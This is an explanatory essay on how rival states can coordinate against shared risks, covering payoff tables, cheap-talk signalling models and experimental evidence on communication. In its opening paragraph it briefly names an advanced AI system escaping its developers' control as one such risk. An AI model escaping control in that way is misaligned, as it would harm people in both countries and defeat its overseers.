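# Communication and Credible Coordination Between Rival States on Shared Risks

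## Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken: the games and the terms

Rival states often face dangers that neither can remove alone. An arms race costs both money and may end in a war that neither wanted. An accident on one side can look like an attack to the other, and an advanced AI system that escapes its developers' control could do damage in both countries. A shared risk is a danger that harms both rivals whichever of them causes it. Can the two governments cooperate against such a risk if they will not talk?

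Much of the thinking on this question borrows from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American military research organisation, persuaded two colleagues to play a simple game a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker then made up a story to explain the game to psychologists. In the story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and rewards each for confessing. Both confess, and both end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

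### The prisoner's dilemma

In this version of the game, two states, A and B, replace the prisoners. Each must decide whether to build a new weapon without knowing the other's decision. The payoffs below use the numbers that the political scientist Robert Axelrod gave as dollar amounts in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. If only one state arms, it gets 5 and its rival gets 0. Each gets 3 if neither arms and 1 if both do. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

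| | B refrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B refrains, A gets 3 by refraining and 5 by arming. If B arms, A gets 0 by refraining and 1 by arming. A does better by arming in both cases, so arming is A's dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. B faces the same payoffs, so both arm and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had refrained.

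The argument uses only the order of the payoffs, so it would still hold if the 5 were 50. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each player also needs to know only its own payoffs, so even a perfectly reliable report of B's plans would not change A's best choice.

Officials sometimes reason this way. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage; if only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the two lines would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum favoured building. It never mentioned the fourth outcome, in which neither side builds and both keep their money, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly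 biased the analysis.

### The stag hunt

In the next example, only one payoff changes. A state that arms alone gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because the weapon is expensive and gives little advantage over a rival without one.

| | B refrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A arms** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A should still arm if B arms, since 1 beats 0, but should refrain if B refrains, since 3 beats 2. Neither state has a dominant strategy any more. Each wants to cooperate if the other will and to defect if the other will not, which is the defining feature of a stag hunt, or assurance game. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though any one of them can desert to chase a smaller animal alone. In some versions the deserter's catch is the same whatever the others do. *The Stag Hunt*, a book about the game, also includes versions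 like this one, in which a deserter does slightly better if the other hunter stays at his post.

A should refrain only if it thinks B is at least as likely to refrain as to arm. Suppose A believes B will refrain with probability *p*. Refraining gives A an expected payoff of 3*p*, because A gets 3 if B refrains and 0 if B arms. Arming gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, because A gets 2 if B refrains and 1 if B arms. Refraining is better when 3*p* exceeds 1 + *p*, which happens when *p* is greater than one half. At exactly one half, the two choices have the same expected payoff.

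The threshold depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) has a war-and-peace version of the game with payoffs of 4 for mutual peace, 3 for attacking a peaceful neighbour, 2 for mutual war and 0 for being attacked while at peace. The same calculation gives a threshold of two thirds, so a government that is only 60 per cent sure its neighbour will choose peace should still prepare for war, even though mutual peace has the highest payoff.

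Making a state less vulnerable can therefore make it easier to cooperate with. If A's defences raise its payoff in the arming table from 0 to one half when B alone arms, the confidence A needs in B's cooperation falls from one half to one third. Jervis illustrates this with Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with stable politics, could watch disturbances on the Continent and wait to act until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would already have been in grave danger by then, so it interfered early and often in its neighbours' affairs.

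### Chicken

In chicken, arming alone still gives a state 5, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the 1 and the 0 are swapped. A state that holds back while its rival arms now gets 1, and mutual arming gives each side 0, the worst result for both.

| | B refrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A arms** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B refrains, A should arm and take 5 rather than 3. If B arms, A should refrain and take 1 rather than 0. This game is called chicken: each state wants to do the opposite of what the other does, and each would much rather be the one that arms. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences illustrates it with two countries that both claim a patch of territory and can mobilise troops or hold back. A country that mobilises alone takes the land without a fight, but war is likely if both mobilise. The Academy adds that some governments would find backing down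 more humiliating than war, and in that case the game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. A leader's view of backing down can therefore swap the 1 and the 0, even if neither country's arsenal changes.

According to Jervis, chicken encourages each side to try to convince the other that it will stand firm. A side can do this by committing itself in advance, appearing irrational or pretending not to understand the situation. Because both sides dread the same disaster, they share an interest in avoiding it, but each can also use it to threaten the other.

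### Nash equilibrium

The Princeton mathematician John Nash gave game theory its standard way of predicting the outcome of such games. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Each cell of a payoff table can be tested by asking whether either state would regret its choice, given what the other did. If neither would, the cell is an equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual arming is the only equilibrium. If both states refrain, A can raise its payoff to 5 by arming, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. The stag hunt has two pure-strategy equilibria: both states refrain, or both arm. Mutual arming is an equilibrium there because a state that disarmed alone would drop from 1 to 0. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, or even the best one available. Thomas Schelling, the economist who brought these games into the study of nuclear strategy,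 thought peace was the most plausible result of a stag hunt when both sides were rational and sure of each other's payoffs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that some game theorists disagree.

Chicken also has two equilibria in which each state's choice is certain. In both, exactly one state arms, and the difficulty is deciding which one. If nothing singles out either state, a third equilibrium becomes more plausible, in which each state arms with some probability. With the payoffs above, that probability is two thirds. When one state arms with that probability, its rival averages 5/3 whether it arms or refrains, so neither state gains by changing. Both states then arm four times in nine and both refrain only once in nine.

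One remedy is to raise the payoff for the state that gives way. If it received 2 instead of 1, each side would arm with probability one half, and the chance of the mutual disaster would fall from four ninths to one quarter. The Academy draws a similar lesson from its mobilisation game, in which improving the loser's payoff matters as much for avoiding war as limiting the winner's gain.

### The security dilemma

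The security dilemma is the usual explanation for why a state that has no wish to conquer anyone ends up with payoffs like these. Jervis uses the term for the fact that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping. The same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, so Germany had cause for alarm whatever Britain intended. Intentions can also change. Leaders who are content with the status quo cannot commit their successors to it, so a rival has to plan for the successors too.

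Whether such states face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends partly on military technology. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) follows Jervis in treating the balance between attack and defence as the deciding factor. Where attack has the advantage, arming first brings such a large gain that a state does better to arm even if its rival shows restraint, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Where defence has the advantage, each state prefers mutual restraint to a lead in weapons, and they are in a stag hunt.

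Cooperation seems easier in a stag hunt, but a little doubt can prevent it. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) model two states that each have a private cost of arming. This cost is the state's type, meaning a private characteristic that its rival can only guess. A state that arms alone makes a small gain, and a state that refrains while the other arms takes a large loss. Suppose the gain is 1, the loss is 10, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 9. One state in nine then has a cost below 1 and will arm whatever its rival does, a motive Baliga and Sjöström call greed. The other eight would all refrain if they were sure their rival would too.

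Neither state can be sure that its rival is not greedy. The one-in-nine risk that it is makes arming the safer course for every state whose cost of arming is below 2. Two states in nine will then arm, which is enough to make states with costs below 3 arm too, then those with costs below 4, and so on until every state arms. If costs run up to 18 instead, some states would refuse to arm even against an armed rival, and the process stops at a cost of 2, with one state in nine arming. The result therefore depends on whether such states exist, which a table of four numbers cannot show.

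Acharya and Ramsay reach an even more pessimistic result with a different model, in which each state gets a slightly imprecise reading of the balance between attack and defence. Both states may be certain that they are in a stag hunt, and certain that the other is certain, but doubts at higher levels (is it certain that I am certain that it is certain?) still leave mutual arming as the only equilibrium, provided that arming is not too risky a choice for a state in doubt. Cabinets do not reason through so many levels, and Acharya and Ramsay offer this reasoning as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about one another.

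*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and calls for better models of how states enforce agreements with no government above them. The objection has merit because real rivals choose among many weapons over many years and watch each other as they do. The payoff tables are more useful for working out what a given remedy would have to change than for predicting what two particular governments will do.

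### Communication, commitment and cooperation

The tables help distinguish three things that discussions of diplomacy often confuse. Communication means sending information, for example through a speech, a telephone call or a set of test results. It can change what a rival believes. This matters in the stag hunt, where A's choice depends on whether *p* is above or below one half. But in a prisoner's dilemma that the two sides play once, A should arm whatever it believes about B.

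Commitment means changing what a state will later want or be able to do. In Schelling's example, a general burns the bridges behind his own troops, which removes the option of retreat. A penalty can change what a state wants. If some arrangement cost any state 3 points for arming in the prisoner's dilemma, arming alone would pay 2 instead of 5, mutual arming would pay −2 instead of 1, and refraining would become the dominant strategy. It is hard to find an arrangement that would actually impose the cost. Oye (1985) observes in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that states cannot hand ultimate control of their conduct to any higher authority, and so cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises.

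Cooperation is the joint outcome, here the cell in which both states refrain. Keohane, in *After Hegemony*, distinguishes it from both discord and harmony. Two states that never wanted the weapon would be in harmony, because both would refrain without either having to adjust its policy to suit the other.

The three do not always occur together in practice. Governments can exchange messages for years and keep arming. A state can also bind itself without telling its rival, for instance by dismantling a factory, but this will influence the rival only if the rival finds out. That requires some communication, though a satellite photograph may be enough. In a stag hunt, if A visibly refrains before B has to choose, B does best to refrain as well, and both get 3 without any conversation. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same opening move would let B get 5 by not refraining.

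Two claims about dialogue, meaning an exchange of words between governments, therefore need separate tests. The first is that dialogue is enough for cooperation. John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 economics prize with Nash, denies this in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). He says that if players cannot make enforceable agreements, their ability to communicate "will be of no real help toward a cooperative outcome". That is too sweeping for the stag hunt, where Baliga and Sjöström find that cheap talk (messages that are free to send, bind no one and cannot be checked) can sometimes stop the spiral of fear.

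The other claim is that dialogue is necessary. Axelrod rejects it for players who meet repeatedly with no known end: "They do not need words, because their deeds speak for them." Restraint between governments that are not on speaking terms is evidence against the claim, whereas a summit followed by an arms race is evidence only that talking is not enough.

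## When words alone can change what a rival does

Suppose A tells B "I will refrain" just before the two states make a one-time choice about whether to build the weapon. In a prisoner's dilemma, B is still better off arming whether or not it believes the message, and A has no reason to keep its word. A conditional promise ("I will refrain if you do") doesn't change this, because neither state sees the other's choice before making its own.

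Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, ask why so many introductions to the prisoner's dilemma stress that the prisoners are in separate cells, when talking would not help them. They point out that real prisoners might use a conversation to change the game, since one could threaten to kill the other for confessing and might be believed. But such a threat adds a penalty for confessing, whereas cheap talk leaves the payoffs unchanged.

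In the stag hunt, a message can change B's choice, because B should refrain if it thinks A is more than 50 per cent likely to refrain. If B's estimate starts at 40 per cent and A's message raises it to 60, B switches from arming to refraining. A then has a reason to do as it said, since it gets 3 by refraining alongside B and only 2 by arming.

### Aumann's objection

A's message may not change B's opinion at all. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann argued that in games like this one it cannot. If A has already decided to arm, it will get 2 if B refrains and 1 if B arms, so it says "I will refrain" to encourage B to refrain. If A has decided to refrain, it will get 3 if B refrains and 0 if B arms, so it sends the same message. B therefore learns only that A wants it to refrain, which B already knew.

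Suppose B thinks that out of 100 governments in A's position, 40 would refrain and 60 would arm. If all 100 send the reassuring message, B's confidence that A will refrain stays at 40 per cent, and B should arm. If 30 of the 60 were too scrupulous to lie and said nothing, the message would come from 40 honest governments and 30 liars. B's confidence on hearing it would rise to 57 per cent, and B should refrain. But each of the 30 silent governments would get 1 instead of 2. If governments care only about the payoffs in the table, all 30 will send the message too, and B will again learn nothing from it.

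In Aumann's own, harsher example, two players who cooperate get 9 each, two who defect get 7 each, and a lone defector gets 8 while its partner gets 0. Cooperating makes sense only if a player is more than seven-eighths sure that the other will cooperate. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

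The objection applies only if a player who means to defect still gains from the other's cooperation. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) contrasts Aumann's game with one in which the defector's payoff is the same whatever the other player does, as when a hunter who leaves a stag hunt to catch a hare gets the same hare whether or not his companion keeps hunting the stag. Such a player has nothing to gain by lying. Arms races are seldom like this, because a state that has decided to build a weapon would nearly always rather face a rival without one.

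Joseph Farrell had already offered a partial reply in 1988. According to Charness, he found the criticism compelling if a player chooses its move before its message, but thought the matter unclear if the message comes first. A government that has already ordered the weapon will say whatever helps it, but one that is still undecided when it speaks may conclude that, if its rival will believe a promise of restraint, it does best to keep that promise. Laboratory tests have produced evidence for both sides of this argument.

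### Self-committing and self-signalling messages

Farrell and Rabin distinguish two tests that a sceptical listener should apply to a message. A message is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker does best to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. In their example of a message that passes both tests, two colleagues want to have dinner together and have several equally good restaurants to choose from. If one says "I'm off to Eatery 2" and the other believes it, both will go there. Someone heading elsewhere would have no reason to say it.

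The same tests sort the messages that a state might send.

| Game | Message | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | "I will refrain" | No | No |
| Stag hunt | "I will refrain" | Yes | No |
| Stag hunt in which arming pays the same whatever the rival does | "I will refrain" | Yes | Yes, since a liar gains nothing |
| Chicken | "I will arm" | Yes | No |

In chicken, a state may be tempted to threaten to arm when it doesn't mean to. If B believes A's threat, B gives way, and A then does best to arm as it said. But A would also want B to believe the threat if it privately planned to hold back, because it would get 3 instead of 1 if B gave way.

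Farrell and Rabin accept that "I will refrain" is not self-signalling in Aumann's game, but they suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate. They compare it to one firm proposing to another that both cut output. This proposal is not self-signalling either, because the firm would like its rival to cut output even if it intends to cheat. Antitrust law nevertheless discourages competitors from talking about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think experience supports the law. The comparison is suggestive, but firms in a market meet repeatedly and can punish a cheat later, which two states that choose only once cannot do.

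Cheap talk can also fail however it is worded. If the listener has decided to ignore everything the speaker says, the speaker may as well talk at random, and if the speaker talks at random, the listener is right to ignore it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Every cheap-talk game has one, so mathematics can show that talk between two governments might work, but not that it must. Farrell and Rabin find this equilibrium absurd when the two sides share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie, since people normally start from the literal meaning of a remark and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

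Speakers can also describe their own traits rather than their plans. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, an employer has a demanding job and an easy one to fill, and an applicant knows her own ability. If an able applicant would be bored in the easy job and a less able one would be overwhelmed in the demanding job, she will tell the truth and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her description of herself. In between, when she would like to exaggerate only a little, she can credibly give a rough description of her ability but not a precise one.

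Talk alone is credible only when different types of speaker want different responses. In an arms race, every type of state wants its rival to refrain from arming, so talk seems unable to reveal a state's type. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how talk can still be informative by examining which states would give something up to be certain about what their rival will do.

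### How a few greedy states can make a race certain

Their model is the full version of the spiral of fear described earlier. In A's payoffs below, *d* is the loss from refraining while B arms, μ (mu) is the gain from arming alone, and *c* is the cost of arming. B's payoffs follow the same pattern.

| | B refrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0 | −*d* |
| **A arms** | μ − *c* | −*c* |

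The state's type is its cost *c*, which covers much more than money. Baliga and Sjöström mention the prestige of leading a nuclear power, the wish to please an important constituency, access to foreign expertise and fissile material, and how strongly a leader would prefer to spend the money on relieving poverty. Because these factors are specific to one country or one leader, A can't infer anything about B's cost from its own.

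If *c* lies between μ and *d*, the state has stag hunt preferences. States with *c* below μ are greedy, and they are rare when μ is small. If A thinks B will arm with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is −*pd* from refraining and (1 − *p*)μ − *c* from arming. A should therefore arm if *c* is below (1 − *p*)μ + *pd*. A higher *p* raises that limit, so more types of state arm.

A hypothetical case shows how far the fear can spread. Suppose the gain is 0.05, the loss is 1, and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If states expect their rival to arm with probability *x*, the share that do best to arm is 0.05 + 0.95*x*. With no fear, *x* is 0 and only the greedy 5 per cent arm. But every state can work that out, and an *x* of 0.05 means that 9.75 per cent should arm. Repeating the reasoning raises the share to 14.3 per cent, then past one half at the fourteenth step and 99 per cent at the ninetieth.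 The share settles only when it equals the probability that states expect, which happens only when *x* is 1 and every state arms.

These are steps in an argument and take no time, so a government that follows the reasoning to its end arms at once. Making the greedy states rarer does not help. If only 1 per cent of states are greedy, the rule becomes 0.01 + 0.99*x*, which also settles only at 100 per cent.

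The spread depends on how many states have fairly low costs. Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition requires that, for every level of cost *c*, the share of states with costs no higher than *c* be at least *c*/*d*. They prove that when this condition holds, the game has only one equilibrium, in which both states arm whatever their types. This is true however small the gain from arming alone, even though every type, including the greedy, prefers mutual restraint to mutual arming.

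The condition fails if low-cost states are scarce. Suppose the gain is still 0.05 and the loss 1, but only 5 per cent of states have costs below 0.5. If a state with a cost of 0.5 expects all of those states to arm, it faces a 5 per cent risk of losing 1 by not arming. Including the 95 per cent chance of gaining 0.05, arming is worth about 0.10 to it, far less than the cost, so it refrains. States with higher costs also refrain, and the fear spreads no further. They can still end up in an arms race if each becomes convinced that its rival will arm, but a few greedy states no longer force one on them.

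*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) describes a simpler model with a much milder result. Its only two types are normal states, which have stag hunt preferences, and bad states, which always take the aggressive action. Suppose a normal state gets 1 from mutual peace, 0 from mutual conflict, 1/2 from a surprise attack on a peaceful rival, and −1 from being the victim of one. Normal states can then keep trusting each other as long as no more than one rival in three is bad. The model has no nearly greedy states, which would be the first to turn aggressive out of fear, so fear never starts to spread. Leaders' attitudes to arming presumably vary by degree, which favours Baliga and Sjöström's version, but no government can measure the distribution on which their result depends.

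The spread also requires doubt on both sides. Suppose everyone knows that B's cost of arming is high enough that a small risk of meeting a greedy rival would not make it arm. Then B can refrain, and A can safely refrain too, unless it is greedy.

### Baliga and Sjöström's talking equilibrium

Before choosing, each state now sends a cheap-talk message, either "Dove" (conciliatory) or "Hawk" (aggressive). Both states send their messages at the same time.

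States with low costs of arming cannot be relied on to say Hawk while the others say Dove. Saying Hawk would prompt the rival to arm in self-defence, so a low-cost state would rather pass itself off as a dove. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is still certain in any equilibrium with a single dividing line between hawks and doves.

Their solution puts the toughest and the mildest states together and leaves those in between to speak for themselves.

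| Type | Cost of arming | Message | Conduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Lowest, including all greedy states | Dove | Arms whatever the rival said |
| Fairly tough | Slightly higher | Hawk | Refrains if the rival said Hawk, arms if it said Dove |
| Normal | All higher costs | Dove | Refrains if the rival said Dove, arms if it said Hawk |

A very tough state will arm regardless, so it sends Dove, the message that most often keeps its rival from arming. Dove works best because most states are normal, and a normal state refrains from arming only when both sides have sent dovish messages. A normal state also sends Dove, because a hawkish message would lead to an arms race with almost any rival. It accepts that a very tough rival will sometimes deceive it.

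A fairly tough state dislikes that gamble. Arming costs it little enough that it would rather arm than risk refraining alone, but it is not greedy and would refrain if it knew its rival would too. It can find this out by saying Hawk. If both states say Hawk, each learns that the other is not greedy, and both refrain. If only one says Hawk, both arm. A fairly tough state therefore never ends up unarmed against an armed rival, but it has to arm against every rival that says Dove.

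The theorem requires greedy states to be very rare, so a second invented case uses a gain of 0.001 and a loss of 2, with costs again ranging evenly from 0 to 1. One state in a thousand is then greedy, and without talk every state arms. With these numbers, Baliga and Sjöström's equations give about 93.9 per cent normal states, 3.3 per cent fairly tough and 2.9 per cent very tough. A normal state with a cost of 0.5 loses an average of 0.07 by saying Dove and 0.48 by saying Hawk. The choice is much closer for a fairly tough state with a cost of 0.045, which loses 0.0435 by saying Hawk, 0.0441 by saying Dove and then arming, and 0.059 by saying Dove and trusting other doves.

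In this case both states refrain 88 per cent of the time and both arm about 6 per cent of the time. In the remaining 5 per cent or so, a very tough state arms against a normal one that believed it. With a smaller gain from arming alone, 0.00001, both refrain nearly 99 per cent of the time. The theorem's central claim is that, as this gain shrinks towards zero, talk cuts the chance of a race from one to nearly zero.

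The dovish message works even though some states that send it are lying, because the fairly tough states do not send it. Fear had spread to the normal states through states only slightly more willing to arm than they were. After an exchange of dovish messages, a normal state knows that its rival is either another normal state or one of the few very tough ones, so the risk is small enough to accept. Aumann's objection is partly right, since every type wants an unarmed rival. But the types differ in how much they would give up to know what the rival will do, so they send different messages.

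Baliga and Sjöström show that in any cheap-talk equilibrium that sometimes avoids an arms race, greedy states must sometimes deceive peaceful ones and arm against them, because a greedy state would never reveal that it is greedy. All types are still better off than they would be without talk, when a race is certain.

The equilibrium is demanding because both governments must understand that two hawkish messages lead to restraint and a mixed pair leads to an arms race, which the words themselves hardly suggest. The game also has other equilibria, including one in which the states communicate but both refrain only about half the time, and the babbling equilibrium, in which both always arm. Baliga and Sjöström match several historical episodes to the types in their model, among them the British and German naval negotiations before each world war. Their example of a hawk is Ronald Reagan, who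 called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. This example fits only loosely, because in the model a hawkish message leads to restraint only if the rival sends one too, and Reagan had years in which to change his mind about Soviet intentions.

Talk cannot remove every source of fear, either. Baliga and Sjöström note that it does not help when the problem is a faulty warning system, which may report an attack that neither government intended. Their result also does not apply if striking first brings a large advantage, since a state may then want to attack even a rival it trusts.

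Words can also make matters worse. In their later account of the model, Baliga and Sjöström add a third party that wants a conflict. They show that its messages, though also cheap talk, can set off the fear that talk between the two rivals would have calmed. They cite Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada and derail the Israeli-Palestinian peace process.

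### When the states are unsure which game they are in

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each state knows its own payoffs and is uncertain only about its rival's. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, both states are uncertain about the balance between attack and defence, and each receives a private signal about it. The game is a stag hunt if the true balance is above zero and a prisoner's dilemma otherwise.

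In one version, A reads the balance exactly and B's reading may be wrong by up to 1 in either direction. Suppose B's reading is 2.5. The true balance must lie between 1.5 and 3.5, so B is certain that the game is a stag hunt, and also certain that A is certain, because A sees the true figure. But if that figure is 1.5, A must allow for B having a reading of only 0.5, in which case B could not rule out a true balance below zero. So B cannot be certain that A is certain that B is certain. A reading above 3 would give B that certainty, but adding another round of "A is certain that B is certain" would require a reading above 5, and so on without end.

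The doubt matters because each state's choice depends on what it expects of the other. In the earlier war-and-peace game, a state needs to be at least two thirds sure of its rival. Under Acharya and Ramsay's formula, each further step in the chain (I am two thirds sure that you are two thirds sure, and so on) requires a reading higher by a third of the largest possible error, so no reading is high enough for every step.

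Acharya and Ramsay prove that arming is then the only equilibrium choice at every reading. If a state refrained at some readings, there would be a lowest reading at which either state did so. A state with that reading thinks its rival's is equally likely to be lower or higher, and a rival with a lower reading arms. The state can therefore be at most one half sure that its rival will refrain, but it needs to be two thirds sure to refrain itself. It should arm, which contradicts the assumption that it refrains at that reading. So neither state refrains at any reading, however small the error in the readings.

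The proof fails if a state would refrain from arming even when less than 50% confident that its rival will refrain too. With payoffs of 12 for mutual restraint, 4 for arming whatever the rival does and 0 for refraining alone, a state needs to be only one-third confident. When both readings contain errors, Acharya and Ramsay find an equilibrium in which states refrain at any reading above about 2.2 times the largest possible error. Better defences lower the confidence a state needs, so they may restore cooperation without any communication between the governments.

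Acharya and Ramsay examine whether talk can restore restraint when arming is the only equilibrium. They let the states communicate after seeing their readings and before choosing whether to arm. In a version where the readings are whole numbers, they prove that no form of cheap talk helps, for a reason close to Aumann's. If talk helped, there would be a lowest reading at which a state would refrain from arming after a suitable exchange of messages. A rival whose reading is one step lower intends to arm but still wants the other state to refrain, so it sends whichever message will persuade that state to do so. The state therefore cannot use messages to screen out the rivals it fears.

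Their results for finer readings are narrower. If only one state can speak, talk changes nothing for any finite number of possible messages. If both can speak but each has only two possible messages, both still arm when the reward for meeting restraint with restraint is small enough. The proof covers only cases in which a state needs to be more than seven-eighths sure of its rival, so it just misses Aumann's own payoffs, which require exactly seven-eighths. Acharya and Ramsay say that their bound may be stricter than necessary. They leave open whether talk might succeed if both states had many possible messages. They study only free messages and suspect that costly signals would often work where free ones fail.

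The two models therefore do not contradict each other. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each state is unsure what its rival wants. If A learned B's cost of arming, A would predict B's behaviour better, but its own payoffs would stay the same. States with different costs also have different reasons to speak, and the fairly tough ones will accept more arms races in return for knowing what their rival will do. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, the states are unsure about the situation they both face. If A's reading of that situation were imperfect, A would also learn something about its own payoffs by learning B's reading. States with high and low readings have the same underlying wishes and differ only in their evidence, so no group among them has a separate reason to speak frankly, unlike the fairly tough states in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

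A real rivalry can involve both kinds of doubt. Acharya and Ramsay regard the First World War as the typical case for their model because the powers were unsure how much the technology of the day favoured attack. Baliga and Sjöström cite the arms race before that war as an example of states distrusting each other's motives.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky draw a related distinction between mistrust, which is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, and misunderstanding, which is uncertainty about what the adversary has perceived or how far it trusts in return. Their current example is Taiwan. At a security conference in 2022, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that American policy had not changed and accused China of altering the status quo. His Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, blamed supporters of Taiwanese independence and outside forces. Another assurance from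 either man that his government wanted only to preserve the status quo would not have settled the matter, because they disagreed about what it was.

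## What experiments show about talking before choosing

Since the late 1950s, psychologists and economists have tested these predictions by having people play the games, often for real money. Most experiments use a social dilemma, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Some participants talk before they choose and others choose in silence. Nothing the talkers say binds them, so the theory predicts that in a game played once they will defect as often as the silent participants.

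People cooperate much more when they can talk before choosing. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, reviewed 35 years of published prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that a model of pure self-interest usually failed to fit the results, especially in explaining the role of language. Later papers commonly summarise the early evidence as a rise of about 40 percentage points in cooperation when people can meet and talk.

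Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates of the effect of communication on cooperation. The effect is the difference in average cooperation between people who could talk and people who could not, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much behaviour varies from person to person. The combined effect was 1.01. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average person who could talk cooperated more than about 84 per cent of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages.

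Balliet also worked on a larger analysis, *Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), which found a much smaller average effect of communication. The *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* reports an effect of 0.46, based on 191 estimates from 76 studies, which means that the average person who communicates cooperates more than about 68 per cent of those who don't. Sanctions and communication still raised cooperation more than the other rule changes examined.

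The effect also varies widely between experiments. Jin and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly fall between −0.69 and 1.62. If true effects follow a bell curve, that range implies talk would reduce cooperation in roughly one setting in five. *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* reports one such case, in which strangers made public statements before playing an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some forms of communication did not help, and cooperation fell when players could publicly commit to an action.

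Across the experiments they compared, Jin and colleagues found far more cooperation with two-way communication than with one-way messages. They could not distinguish the effect of one-way messages from that of silence. If the same is true of governments, negotiations are more likely than speeches to lead to cooperation.

Talk also helps more when the players' interests conflict more. Jin and colleagues measure conflict as the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, divided by the gap between the best and worst payoffs. A lower number means a sharper conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma table used earlier, this index is (3 − 1)/(5 − 0), or 0.4. If mutual restraint paid 2 instead of 3, the index would fall to 0.2 and, by their estimates, the effect of talk would rise by about 0.2, nearly half its average size. One likely reason is that people in milder dilemmas often cooperate without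 talking, so talk can add less.

### Why people keep promises that do not bind them

People may dislike breaking promises, in which case their actual payoffs differ from those on the experimenter's sheet. Suppose A and B have promised each other not to arm, and that betraying a partner who kept the promise feels as bad as losing 3 points. Arming alone is then worth 2 instead of 5, and the other payoffs don't change. This gives the stag hunt table from earlier, so A's best choice now depends on how likely B is to keep the promise. Talking can also help each player judge the other's sincerity.

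Other explanations concern the relationship between the players. Strangers who have talked may start to think of themselves as a group and care about its total earnings. Some social psychologists believe that talking creates empathy, which then builds trust, according to *I Cannot Cheat On You After We Talk*. In *Covenants without Swords*, Bicchieri (2002) compared group identity and social norms as explanations and favored norms. On this view, discussing the game reminds people of a shared rule of conduct, such as keeping one's word, which they then follow.

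*How communication increases interpersonal cooperation in mixed-motive situations* reports an experiment using a three-choice version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which talking about the task increased cooperation but talking about something else did not. In a second experiment, both sending a message about the task and receiving a cooperative one increased cooperation. A statistical analysis traced the effect to norms of fairness and trust. These results favour Bicchieri's account over the one based on group identity, because small talk should also have helped if friendliness or a sense of belonging were the main cause. They are less useful for separating norms from a personal dislike of breaking promises, because people discussing the task can also make promises about it.

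The small-talk result gives some reason to doubt that general goodwill will make arms restraint easier, as diplomats sometimes hope it will, at least for a single meeting between strangers. It also gives some reason to expect more from discussing the weapons themselves.

### Tests of Aumann's objection

In theory, talk can help players coordinate in a stag hunt, and experiments measure how often it does. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Russell Cooper and colleagues (1992) used a version in which the safe choice paid the same whatever the other player did. Pairs who could not communicate almost never reached the better outcome. They reached it about half the time when one player could send a message, and nearly always when both could. Two-way messages probably worked better because both players needed reassurance, and with one-way messages the sender got no promise in return.

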